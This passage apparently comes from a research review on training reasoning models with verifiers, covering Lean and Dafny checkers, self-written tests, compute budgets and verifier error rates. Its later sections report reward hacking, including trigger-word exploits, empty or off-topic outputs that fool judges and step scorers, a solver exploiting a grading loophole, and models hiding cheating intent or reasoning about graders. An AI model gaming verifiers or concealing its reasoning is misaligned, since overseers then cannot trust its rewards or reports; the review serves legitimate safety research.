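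The best evidence for the effect of training alone is a test on 91 easier contest problems, without revision rounds, in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas. However, the judge was the model's own final verifier, which probably favors a policy trained on its scores. Shao and colleagues report no single-attempt scores for the IMO or the Putnam, and no results for a policy trained without the self-assessment reward. The contest results therefore show the combined effect of training and search, but not how much each contributes.

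### What a proof assistant sends back

A proof assistant such as Lean replaces the judging model with an exact check. The policy writes its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message and the location of the error.

Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, counted the messages that one 8-billion-parameter prover triggered on the 244 test problems of MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. Three messages made up about half of the total:

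| Message | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "linarith failed to find a contradiction" | 22.6% | an automatic routine for linear inequalities could not prove the step |
| "unknown identifier" | 16.3% | the proof uses a name that Lean doesn't recognize |
| "unsolved goals" | 13.6% | something still needs proving |

Lean's error messages are accurate, but they don't always reveal the underlying mistake. An "unknown identifier" error may mean that the policy misremembered a lemma's name in a sound argument, or that it relied on a theorem that doesn't exist. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can learn repairs that work across problems, because many different failed proofs produce the same few messages. The paper presents a dataset built for this purpose, with 260,000 examples that pair failed proofs and their messages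 with repairs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on it repaired proofs better than the strongest open model tested.

### Training on retries after a failed formal proof

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, ran a direct comparison of training with and without retries. They took two existing 7-billion-parameter provers and first showed them a few thousand worked examples, including corrections. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote a proof, received Lean's message if it failed, and revised it once. A second version used the same algorithm and reward but no messages. These are the shares of MiniF2F problems solved in at least one of 32 tries:

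| Starting model | Before training | Trained without messages | Trained with messages, first proof only | Trained with messages, after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 63.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 76.6% |

The first proofs were no better than those of the model trained without messages, so the whole advantage came from the revision at test time. Part of that advantage may just come from having more tries. Before any of this training, Kimina-Prover rose from 63.1% to 67.2% when it got 128 tries instead of 32.

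*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that the error messages matter. During reinforcement learning, half the inputs asked for a new proof and half for a correction. With 32 tries, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 88.1% of MiniF2F without corrections and 90.4% with up to two rounds of them. Without corrections, it needed 128 tries to reach 90.5%. Removing the error messages from the retries lowered performance significantly. The paper does not compare the model with one trained only on new proofs, so the results show that corrections help at test time but leave open whether practicing them improves first attempts.

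An experiment with Dafny, a language for writing programs along with proofs that they meet a specification, had the opposite result from Ji and colleagues' comparison. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, the policy got up to four attempts, and success on attempt *t* earned a reward of 0.75<sup>*t*−1</sup>. Of 320 logged validation episodes, 90 ended with a verified program, 87 on the first attempt and only three on a retry. In more than half of the training episodes that began with a failure, the policy ended up submitting empty or nearly empty code. This policy had started from a general-purpose model, whereas Ji and colleagues' provers had already been trained on corrections, which may explain the difference.

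The thesis also reports a verified rate of 31.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model with retries and a score of 9.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model with single-attempt training. Because the models differ in size and had different rewards, we can't infer much about retries from these figures.

A policy trained with access to a checker doesn't have to become dependent on it. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) can call Lean and other tools freely within a fixed budget, and its reward depends only on whether the final proof passes. Over training, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. The policy apparently needed less trial and error, even though the reward did not penalize tool calls.

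### Code that the policy tests itself

For ordinary programs, tests take the place of a proof assistant. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, trained a policy to write its own. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a program.
2. It writes tests, each with an input and the expected output.
3. A Python interpreter runs the program on the tests and returns the results.
4. The policy uses the results to revise the program.

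Training allowed up to three rounds. Each training problem came with a reference solution, and the system ran only the tests that this solution passed, so the feedback was accurate. After training, there is no reference solution, so the system runs every test the policy writes.

Most of the reward depends on the last program's pass rate on the problem's own tests, and it applies to the whole episode. Each turn also earns a smaller reward:

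| Turn | Extra reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First program | its pass rate | passes 40%: 0.40 |
| Tests | share that are valid, plus the next program's improvement | 3 of 4 valid, next program gains 60 points: 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35 |
| Revised program | improvement in pass rate | from 40% to 100%: 0.60 |

The reward for the tests never flows back to the program they check. Jin and colleagues warn that if a reward for judging programs correctly also flowed back to the programs, the policy could start writing obviously broken ones because they are easy to judge. Jiang and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in PAG when the first attempt earned no reward.

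These are the shares of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, when each 32-billion-parameter policy could test and revise its programs:

| Training | First program | After 5 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 33.4% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Several rounds, reward for the last program only | 32.7% | 35.9% | 36.1% |
| Several rounds, with turn rewards | 34.8% | 37.2% | 37.7% |

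The policy trained on single attempts gained nothing from revising, so the revision loop alone doesn't explain the improvement. With turn rewards, the first program improved by 1.4 points over single-attempt training, and eight rounds of revision added another 2.9. After 25 rounds, the score reached 38.7%. Rewarding only the last program taught the policy to revise but did not improve its first program. Under this reward, the policy also broke about 1.3% of its initially correct programs during revision, compared with none under the full method.

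The improvement in first programs is less certain than the benefit of revision. When Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, the version trained on single attempts scored 39.0% on its first program. The ReVeal versions scored 40.6% when training allowed three rounds, 38.6% with five and 37.3% with one. All three ReVeal versions scored above 39.0% once they could revise.

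### What exact checking leaves open

Informal grading is unreliable because it can reject valid proofs and accept flawed ones. For a given formal statement, Lean makes neither error, except that it rejects a valid proof if checking it exceeds the time limit.

But Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. A careless translation of the circle problem might reduce it to proving that 2 × π × 2 = 4 × π. Lean would accept the proof, although the statement has nothing to do with area. Such mistakes are common in training data. Lin and colleagues report that more than 80% of a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier dataset were wrongly formalized. The rate for the whole dataset is probably lower, because mistranslated statements are often false and so remain unsolved.

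A false statement wastes training time, and one that is too weak rewards the wrong behavior. For example, one Dafny task required only that the result be at least 0. The policy wrote code that always returned 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it.

Tests have a similar gap. A program that computes a circle's area as 2πr passes tests at radius 0 and radius 2, because 2πr equals the correct πr² at both values. A test at radius 3 would expose the mistake. ReVeal rewards all three tests equally for being valid, and only its bonus for improving the next program favors the test that finds the bug. The model can also write incorrect tests, which again leads to false rejections. By the end of training, about 88% of ReVeal's tests were valid.

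### How far this applies to informal reasoning

With an exact checker, the policy gets a retry only when its proof or program has failed, and repairing it raises the reward. It never has to retry a correct answer because of flawed reasoning, a case where a retry couldn't raise a reward based on the answer. The experiments with Lean and ReVeal are therefore evidence about sending back wrong answers, but they don't show whether to send back right answers with flawed reasoning.

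Lean's error messages are accurate, whereas a language model's critique may describe a flaw that isn't there, so retries on informal proofs will probably waste more attempts. But a critique can explain why a whole approach won't work, which a Lean error such as "unsolved goals" can't do.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the closest match, because it grades informal reasoning and its reward depends on that grade. Its results make withholding reward look practical at a large scale, provided the designer can get expert labels and check the verifier's explanations. However, the verifier grades only the submitted proof, so the policy can reason badly while thinking and still earn full reward if it then writes a sound proof.

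## What each design costs in computation

Checking reasoning and retrying both use computation that could go toward more attempts. A fair test of either therefore gives answer-only grading as many extra attempts as that computation allows, and few experiments so far do that.

### Counting tokens

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model with *P* parameters needs about 2*P* arithmetic operations to write one token. If the policy and the verifier are the same size, we can compare computation by counting the tokens they write.

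Let an attempt take *s* tokens and a check *c* tokens. Comparing an answer with a key costs almost nothing, so an answer-only episode costs *s*, and an episode in which the verifier also reads the attempt costs *s* + *c*. If the verifier sends back a share *q* of first attempts once, and checks the second attempts too, the expected cost is

$$E = (s + c)(1 + q)$$

Suppose an attempt takes 8,000 tokens, checking its reasoning takes 2,000, and the verifier sends back 90% of first attempts for one retry. The first attempt and its check use 10,000 tokens, and the retry and its check add 9,000 on average, for a total of 19,000. Eight such episodes use as many tokens as 19 answer-only attempts, which skip the reasoning check.

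| Episode | Expected tokens | Answer-only attempts for the price of eight |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, answer only | 8,000 | 8 |
| One attempt, reasoning checked if the answer is right | 8,100 | 8.1 |
| One attempt, reasoning always checked | 10,000 | 10 |
| 90% sent back once, every attempt checked | 19,000 | 19 |

The second row assumes that 5% of answers are right. If a wrong answer gets no reward anyway, as under Wang and colleagues' rule, the verifier only has to read the reasoning behind right answers. Withholding reward for flawed reasoning then adds very little computation on hard problems, but at a 60% success rate it adds 1,200 tokens per attempt, or 15%.

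Sending back only lucky guesses also takes little computation on hard problems, because few attempts are lucky guesses. If a third of the right answers are lucky guesses, an episode uses about 8,270 tokens, including a check of each retry. Most of the computation used in sending attempts back goes to wrong answers.

These figures exclude the training update and the processing of input text. For a retry, the policy has to process its previous attempt and the critique. Processing input could more than double the arithmetic required for the 19,000-token episode, but GPUs process existing text much more efficiently than they generate new text.

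### How often a retry has to succeed

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, so on a hard problem the extra tokens have to make a right answer more likely to appear in the group. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, eight attempts include a right answer 34% of the time and 19 attempts do so 62% of the time. For eight episodes with retries to match the 19 attempts, each episode must succeed with probability *P*, where

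$$(1-P)^8 = (1-0.05)^{19}, \quad\text{so}\quad P \approx 11.5\%$$

If the verifier sends back only wrong attempts, retries must succeed about 7.2% of the time to reach that figure. A retry that does no better than a fresh attempt would leave *P* at 9.5%, and using the same compute for more attempts would have worked better. In this example, the critique has to raise the success rate by almost half to justify the compute it uses.

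The target for *P* depends on the verifier's size. If the verifier is four times as large as the policy, each check takes as much computation as an attempt, and *P* has to reach 17.7%. If the verifier is a quarter of the policy's size, *P* only has to reach 9.8%.

Even this comparison is biased toward retries, because 19 attempts at one problem may not be the best use of the tokens. The same number of tokens would cover groups of eight attempts on 2.4 problems, yielding an average of 0.80 mixed groups instead of 0.62. *P* would have to be about 18% to match that.

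That alternative depends on having other problems that are just as useful. If single attempts succeed only 0.1% of the time, a set of 19 includes a correct answer less than 2% of the time, and to match that, retries have to raise an episode's success rate only to about 0.24%. Wu and Raghunathan's "hardest" problems come close to this. Qwen3-8B had failed all 32 tries at each of them, but with the trained verifier's critiques it solved 5.5% by the end of the loop. Retries are therefore the best use of computation on problems that the policy almost never solves but that a designer particularly wants it to learn.

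Token use also depends on when retries are triggered. Suppose an answer key identifies the wrong attempts, and the verifier writes one critique for each. Retrying every wrong attempt in a group of eight would use about 140,000 tokens. Retrying only when all eight are wrong, as Li and colleagues do in MulFeRL, would use about 117,000. The chance of ending up with at least one right answer is the same, because the skipped retries belong to groups that already had one.

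### What the systems spent

Sun and colleagues trained Guided Verifier on 20 GPUs, using 16 to run and update the policy and four to serve the verifier. The verifier took up a fifth of the hardware but generated little text. It typically resolved a problem in two or three turns and averaged about 327 tokens late in training. That average may cover one comment or a whole episode, but even three comments of that length would total less than 1,000 tokens. Because the verifier's GPUs have to be available whenever the policy is waiting for a comment, token counts alone probably understate the computing resources that step-by-step guidance requires.

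Giving the verifier its own earlier comments raised the average to 391 tokens and lowered accuracy. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their system uses more tokens than a policy alone, but they don't adjust for this when comparing it with plain GRPO.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the number of checks is the larger concern. Each run used a cluster of 40 GPUs. If their batch size of 64 refers to problems, 16 attempts per problem over 300 steps would give the verifier about 307,000 attempts to judge. At 2,000 tokens per check, it would process more than 600 million tokens.

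Wang and colleagues also plotted verifiers' accuracy on PRIME against an estimate of the computation they use, the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens written. (Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in some models are only part of the network.) Verifiers that used more computation were generally more accurate, but some did well with relatively little. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before judging agreed with the experts' overall verdict 81.36% of the time, almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B. A version of the same size that doesn't reason first agreed 73.13% of the time. CompassVerifier-32B, which is eight times as large and specializes in matching answers, did about the same, at 73.29%.

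Training can also let a small verifier replace a larger one. In Wu and Raghunathan's loop, replacing the trained 8-billion-parameter verifier with a trained one half its size lowered accuracy on the hard problems only from 27.4% to 26.4%. A trained verifier with 1.7 billion parameters gave 21.7%, slightly more than the 20.6% from an untrained one with 8 billion, while using about a fifth as much computation per token.

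More thorough checking can use up those savings. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, built a verifier that follows a solution from the premises to the answer, then works back from the answer to the premises, and can run Python code along the way:

| Verifier | Tokens per check | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2,560 | 119 s |
| Forward only | 4,114 | 159 s |
| Backward only | 4,235 | 164 s |
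| Both directions | 8,349 | 323 s |

On MATH500, the full 4-billion-parameter verifier was better at picking the best of 128 solutions than a 70-billion-parameter reward model (79.0% versus 55.4%). But a check this long would take more computation than the 8,000-token attempt in the example above. Checking in only one direction halves the computation, and Zhang and colleagues found that either direction alone was competitive with the full version.

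### Equal steps and equal computation

The strongest evidence that retries improve first attempts is Wu and Raghunathan's comparison of training with retries against a longer run of ordinary training. They say the two runs used equal computation but give no count of tokens or operations, so it is only clear that the runs matched in steps.

With the costs in the example above, a training step with retries uses 2.4 times as many tokens as one without, so ordinary training would need 2.4 times as many steps to use the same number of tokens. Wu and Raghunathan's actual ratio depends on how many rounds their training episodes lasted.

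More steps might not have helped, since ordinary training had already stopped improving. Larger groups would have been a better use of the extra computation, because they are more likely to contain a rare right answer. Ren and colleagues made this kind of comparison by giving GRPO twice as many attempts per problem, and their method still did better. Without a similar test of Wu and Raghunathan's method, its gain in first-attempt accuracy shows that critiques can help after ordinary training stalls, but not that they are the most computationally efficient way to make progress.

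Their test-time comparison is more careful. They compared *r* rounds of revision with *r* + 1 independent attempts, from which the verifier picked one it accepted. This equalizes the number of attempts but not the number of tokens, because revisions can differ in length from fresh attempts and the policy needs more input to generate them.

Independent attempts did better than revisions only for the policy that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning without practicing with critiques. A designer who adds retries late in training may therefore gain little from them at first for the computation they use. The trained verifier improved results in every case, whether the policy revised or started again.

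### Dividing a budget between solving and checking

Singhi and colleagues studied the same trade-off at test time. For *S* solutions with *V* checks each, they measure cost as

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The example above has λ = 0.25. Their fine-tuned verifiers had λ = 2, because a careful check of a short solution can be longer than the solution itself.

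One study compared voting, which takes the most common answer among many solutions, with having a verifier score fewer solutions. With the same number of solutions, the verifier looked far better, and it matched voting with a quarter as many. But when the computation used for checking was included, the verifier needed eight times as much as voting to reach the same accuracy on MATH, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, the verifier needed only four times as much to match voting.

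Checking was most useful on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. A fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than an untuned one to reach the same accuracy. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution as the computation budget grows. By their fitted curves, a system with ten times the budget should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

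These results don't transfer directly to training, where an answer key already identifies the right answers with almost no computation. A verifier is therefore harder to justify in one respect, because its checks must improve the reasoning or the next attempt to be worth the computation they use. But voting can't detect a lucky guess, and Singhi and colleagues scored only final answers, so their comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a verifier that can.

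A designer can also check only some of the intermediate steps. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) compares ways of checking intermediate steps on MATH-500. Checking them all took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0% accuracy. Filtering out some steps first, then using a learned heuristic to decide where to use the remaining checks, took 54 calls and gave 51.8% accuracy.

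### Stopping early

Another way to save computation is to stop attempts that are unlikely to succeed. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) did this in *Divergent Paths* while training an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated customer-service tasks. Their predictor compares an unfinished attempt with earlier successes and failures at the same task. When the predictor's confidence is high enough, the program stops the attempt and uses the predicted outcome as the reward.

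| Training | Computation saved | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.8% |
| Every attempt finished | 0% | 35.0% |
| Cautious stopping | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| More aggressive stopping | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Most aggressive stopping | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Gill and colleagues call performance at the 47.3% saving comparable because it is within one standard deviation of the baseline. On average, though, that setting kept only 78% of the improvement from training, probably because of wrong predictions. In a separate test at a 90% confidence threshold, the predictor stopped 45% of attempts early and was wrong about 16% of those, so about 7% of all attempts would have received the wrong reward.

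The method may not carry over to mathematics. The predictor uses only the model's actions and the responses to them, because the written reasoning added no information, but a mathematics problem usually has only reasoning. A predictor of final answers would also treat a lucky guess as a success.

A training program can also abandon whole groups. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, generate a few attempts at each problem and drop it if all of them succeed or all fail, once a mixed group looks unlikely. They compared this with discarding equal-reward groups after generating them in full, and with predicting each problem's difficulty beforehand. These are results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics tests:

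| Method | Attempts generated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every group | 150,000 | 46.5% |
| Discard equal-reward groups after generating them | 630,000 | 54.0% |
| Stop unpromising groups early | 490,000 | 53.3% |
| Predict difficulty beforehand | 150,000 | 53.1% |
| Predict difficulty and stop early | 210,000 | 54.9% |

Nomand and colleagues emphasize the 22% saving from stopping early, but choosing the right problems seems to matter more. Predicting difficulty achieved almost the same accuracy with less than a third as many attempts.

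*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also predicts success rates, but uses them to vary the group's size. It divides a fixed number of attempts among the problems in a batch to reduce the noise in the update.

A more detailed reward can leave fewer groups of attempts useless for training. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, training with rubric-based rewards discarded substantially fewer groups than training with a verifier's verdict on the finished work. Attempts also became shorter during training with the rubric rewards and longer with the verifier's verdict.

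When every attempt in a group fails, a training program can either drop the group or send the attempts back. If it drops groups of eight until it gets one with both successes and failures, it needs about 24 attempts for each usable group at a 5% success rate and about 1,000 at 0.1%. A program that drops problems with a success rate as low as 0.1% will rarely learn to solve them.

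## How a model can game each kind of verifier

If a verifier's mistakes are random, the policy learns more slowly, but more computation can make up for that. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the policy can learn to exploit it, and further training makes the policy better at producing outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Let *m* be the chance that a verifier accepts a bad attempt, and *f* the chance that it rejects a good one. Good attempts then earn 1 − *f* on average and bad ones earn *m*. Training learns from the difference:

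$$J = (1-f) - m = 1 - m - f$$

A perfect verifier has *J* = 1, and one that flips a coin has *J* = 0. Balcan and colleagues' condition for useful retries, *f* + *m* < 1, is the same as *J* > 0. We can also calculate *J* for answer-only grading by treating it as a check on the reasoning. In the circle problem, it accepts the two sound solutions and one of the six flawed attempts, so *J* is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

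Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO. On average, a good attempt's advantage exceeds a bad one's by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *x* is the share of bad attempts at a problem and η is the learning rate, their simplified model of training gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

Every factor other than *J* is positive when *x* is between 0 and 1, so the sign of *J* determines whether *x* rises or falls. Bad attempts die out if *J* is positive, with noise affecting only how long that takes, and take over if *J* is negative. If *x* starts at 1, it stays there, because a policy that never produces a good attempt can't learn even from a perfect verifier.

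*Checking the Checkers* gives error rates for two answer verifiers on MATH-500. The last row below uses the human check of Gemini's judgments in *Miracle Steps*:

| Verifier | Accepts bad attempts | Rejects good attempts | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer check | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model judging answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro judging reasoning | 3% | 17% | 0.80 |

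If these errors were random, all three verifiers could eventually train a policy well, and experiments partly support this. Rad and colleagues added artificial noise to the tests for Python tasks, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved when *J* was above zero and got worse when *J* was below zero. *Checking the Checkers* covers another experiment, in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, leaving *J* at only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise.

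But a Llama model collapsed at a 30% flip rate, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Wrong acceptances also did more harm than false rejections in the Python experiment. With *J* at 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without noise. Slower learning can therefore also mean a worse model if training ends on schedule.

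### Errors with a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when the policy can trigger an error on purpose. Their models practiced sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers altered an exact verifier so that it accepted any attempt containing a chosen word, whatever the answer:

| Word that earns the reward | What the policy learned to write | Final accuracy |
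|---|---|---|
| None | step-by-step arithmetic | 85.6% |
| "Certainly" | the word, then mostly correct arithmetic | 64.3% |
| "python" | code with an invented output | 0.6% |

A word that always earns the reward earns more than the policy's average reward, so if the policy writes it often enough at the start, its use can keep growing until nearly every attempt contains it. By then all the rewards are equal and learning stops. The damage depends on the behavior that comes with the word. "Certainly" comes with careful arithmetic, while "python" leads the model to write as if it had run a program.

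A verifier's error rate before training may not predict the outcome. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, and the policy's accuracy leveled off too early. When they accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors but the policy did worse, probably because the reward now pushed it to overestimate or underestimate.

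False rejections did less harm, though they also led to strange behavior. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Using an exact verifier on one step in ten prevented most of the damage in the milder cases, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct answers.

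Not every natural weakness is this easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Wrong programs did not become more common during training in any of three model families, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. This may be because each weak test accepts a different bug, so the policy has no general trick to learn.

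### Answer checks

When a verifier grades only the final answer, a policy can earn reward by guessing or recalling that answer. Some tasks also allow a more systematic shortcut. For example, one logic benchmark asks for a general rule but checks only the labels the rule predicts. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one trained model listed the labels instead of giving a general rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

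The program that compares answers also makes errors. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four common checkers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one widely used configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, so the checker could reject a correct answer because it ended with a period.

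False rejections can be very common on real attempts. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. At one point in training, the checker found no correct attempt on half of the problems, but the policy had actually failed every attempt on only 35%. On the remaining 15% of problems, the policy had produced a correct answer but none of its attempts earned a reward, so it learned nothing from them. These errors teach a policy to write answers the way the checker expects, which is inefficient but fairly harmless.

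Such programs accept wrong answers less often. One of the checkers in Xin's audit allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts any answer that is off by one when the right answer is 10,000 or more. Suppose a problem asks for the number of non-empty subsets of a set with 14 elements, which is 16,383. A policy that forgets to exclude the empty set would answer 16,384, and this checker would reward it.

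### Judges that read the attempt

A language model that reads the whole attempt is less likely to accept a guess, but it has weaknesses that a simple program doesn't. *Checking the Checkers* describes judges that approved an answer that was only a colon. A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters accepted bad answers 80.6% of the time on average when given single symbols or empty openings such as "Thought Process:", compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became that opening phrase. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

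Training the judge on known tricks prevented the collapses in the second experiment, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' rule limits the damage from gaming the judge by also requiring the right answer. A policy that fools the judge can at worst earn reward for lucky guesses, which answer-only grading would have rewarded anyway. The judge can still do harm by rejecting sound solutions that answer-only grading would have rewarded. The rubric reward in *Miracle Steps* lacks this safeguard because the rubric model's score replaces the answer check. The reward for written proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2 also lacks it, because a proof has no separate answer to check.

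### Step scores

Scores for individual steps let a policy collect reward without finishing the problem. The usual method, like VeriGate, adds up the scores from each step onward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that this caused training to collapse, and proposed a method called PURE. It uses the lowest score instead of the sum. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of step *i*, *n* is the number of steps and *w* is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step *t* is

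$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Suppose an attempt at the circle problem opens with three sensible remarks, then uses a wrong formula and calculates from it. Before GRPO or a similar algorithm subtracts a baseline, the credits are:

| Step | Score | Sum | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | +1 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Says it needs an area | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
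| Plans to use a formula | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Uses the wrong formula | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Calculates the result | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The sum reinforces the opening remarks and discourages the calculation, so the policy learns to talk about the problem and avoid solving it. PURE gives no step a positive credit here. (In practice, it approximates the minimum by giving low scores much more weight.)

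Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on summed rewards collapsed by step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. PURE reached 49.3% without checking answers, slightly above the 48.3% from training that graded only final answers, and learned about three times as fast.

However, these scores come from the best saved version of each model, and PURE eventually failed too. At about training step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right and can't take into account that no solution will follow, so it didn't mark these replies down.

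Adding an answer check on about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%, five points above answer-only training. Nearly all of that lead comes from nine more correct answers on one 40-problem test. Training with the added check also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with two other models, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than five points.

Combining an answer check with step scores can still fail if the step scores count for too much. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training went normally until training step 361. Then long, highly repetitive attempts began to reach right answers. The answer check accepted them, the step scorer had not been trained on such text and did not mark them down, and the policy collapsed by step 365. The researchers tried giving repetitive attempts no reward, but the model learned to repeat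 itself in ways their detector missed.

VeriGate uses summed scores only when every attempt in a group fails, and this restriction probably matters. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when VeriGate's researchers used a step scorer as the main reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In a different study, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a step scorer when the researchers rephrased its solutions, so much of the apparent improvement was in the wording.

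### Retry loops

When a policy can try again, acceptance alone is poor evidence of progress, because each retry gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong attempt. If a verifier has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong attempt, 88% of episodes will end in acceptance within 20 rounds even if every attempt is wrong.

Wu and Raghunathan saw a similar pattern at test time. An untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed about the same. At the same acceptance rate, their trained verifier had three to five times the precision (the share of accepted solutions that were right). Its precision also rose as it accepted more solutions.

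The critiques can make the problem worse than chance would, because they tell the policy what to change to satisfy the verifier. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that settle on a wrong proof that is consistent enough to pass. It cites a system that gave its own proofs full marks in five separate gradings on 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems. A grader with access to a human solution judged most of the proofs completely wrong. Dang and colleagues found that the solver had exploited a loophole in the self-grading instructions, which explains why grading five times didn't help.

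Their remedy takes the doubtful claim out of the proof:

1. A model writes several proofs, and a separate copy lists their gaps.
2. If no proof passes three independent gradings, the model states the missing pieces as claims that can stand alone.
3. Fresh copies, which haven't seen the proof, try to prove each claim and also its opposite.
4. The next attempts receive whatever these copies managed to prove.

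This could also expose the lucky guess in the circle problem. The claim to test would be that a circle of radius *r* has area 2π*r*, which leads to the right answer in the attempt but fails when tested on its own with a radius of 3.

The full system scored 87.6% on the 30 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 per problem. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 85.7%, up from 23.8% for a single attempt. These gains come partly from extra attempts and better grading instructions, so we can't tell how much testing claims separately helped. The study also didn't include training a policy with the method, which would be expensive at about $9 per episode.

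Dang and colleagues also warn against treating a grader's score as a measure of progress, because a promising new idea can expose further difficulties and lower the score. A training program that rewarded improvement in the verifier's score rather than in the answer could therefore discourage important revisions.

In Wu and Raghunathan's training loop, the reward comes from the answer key, so the policy gains nothing by misleading the verifier into accepting a wrong answer. It can still rely on the verifier for help.

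### Whether the reasoning stays an honest record

A reward for sound reasoning can change what the policy writes without changing how it reaches the answer. Suppose the policy remembers that the answer to the circle problem is 4π. It can write a correct derivation from πr² to justify that answer, and a verifier should accept the derivation even though it doesn't describe where the answer came from.

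Developers read a model's reasoning to find out whether it is cheating or pursuing something they didn't intend. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. Penalizing flawed mathematics rewards concealment in a similar way, because a model that can't find a sound argument can still avoid the penalty by writing one whose flaw the verifier won't notice.

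Several of Anthropic's reports on its own models, summarized in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), give evidence that written reasoning is incomplete. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. The summary doesn't connect these findings to rewards for good-looking reasoning, so they don't show that such rewards caused the omissions.

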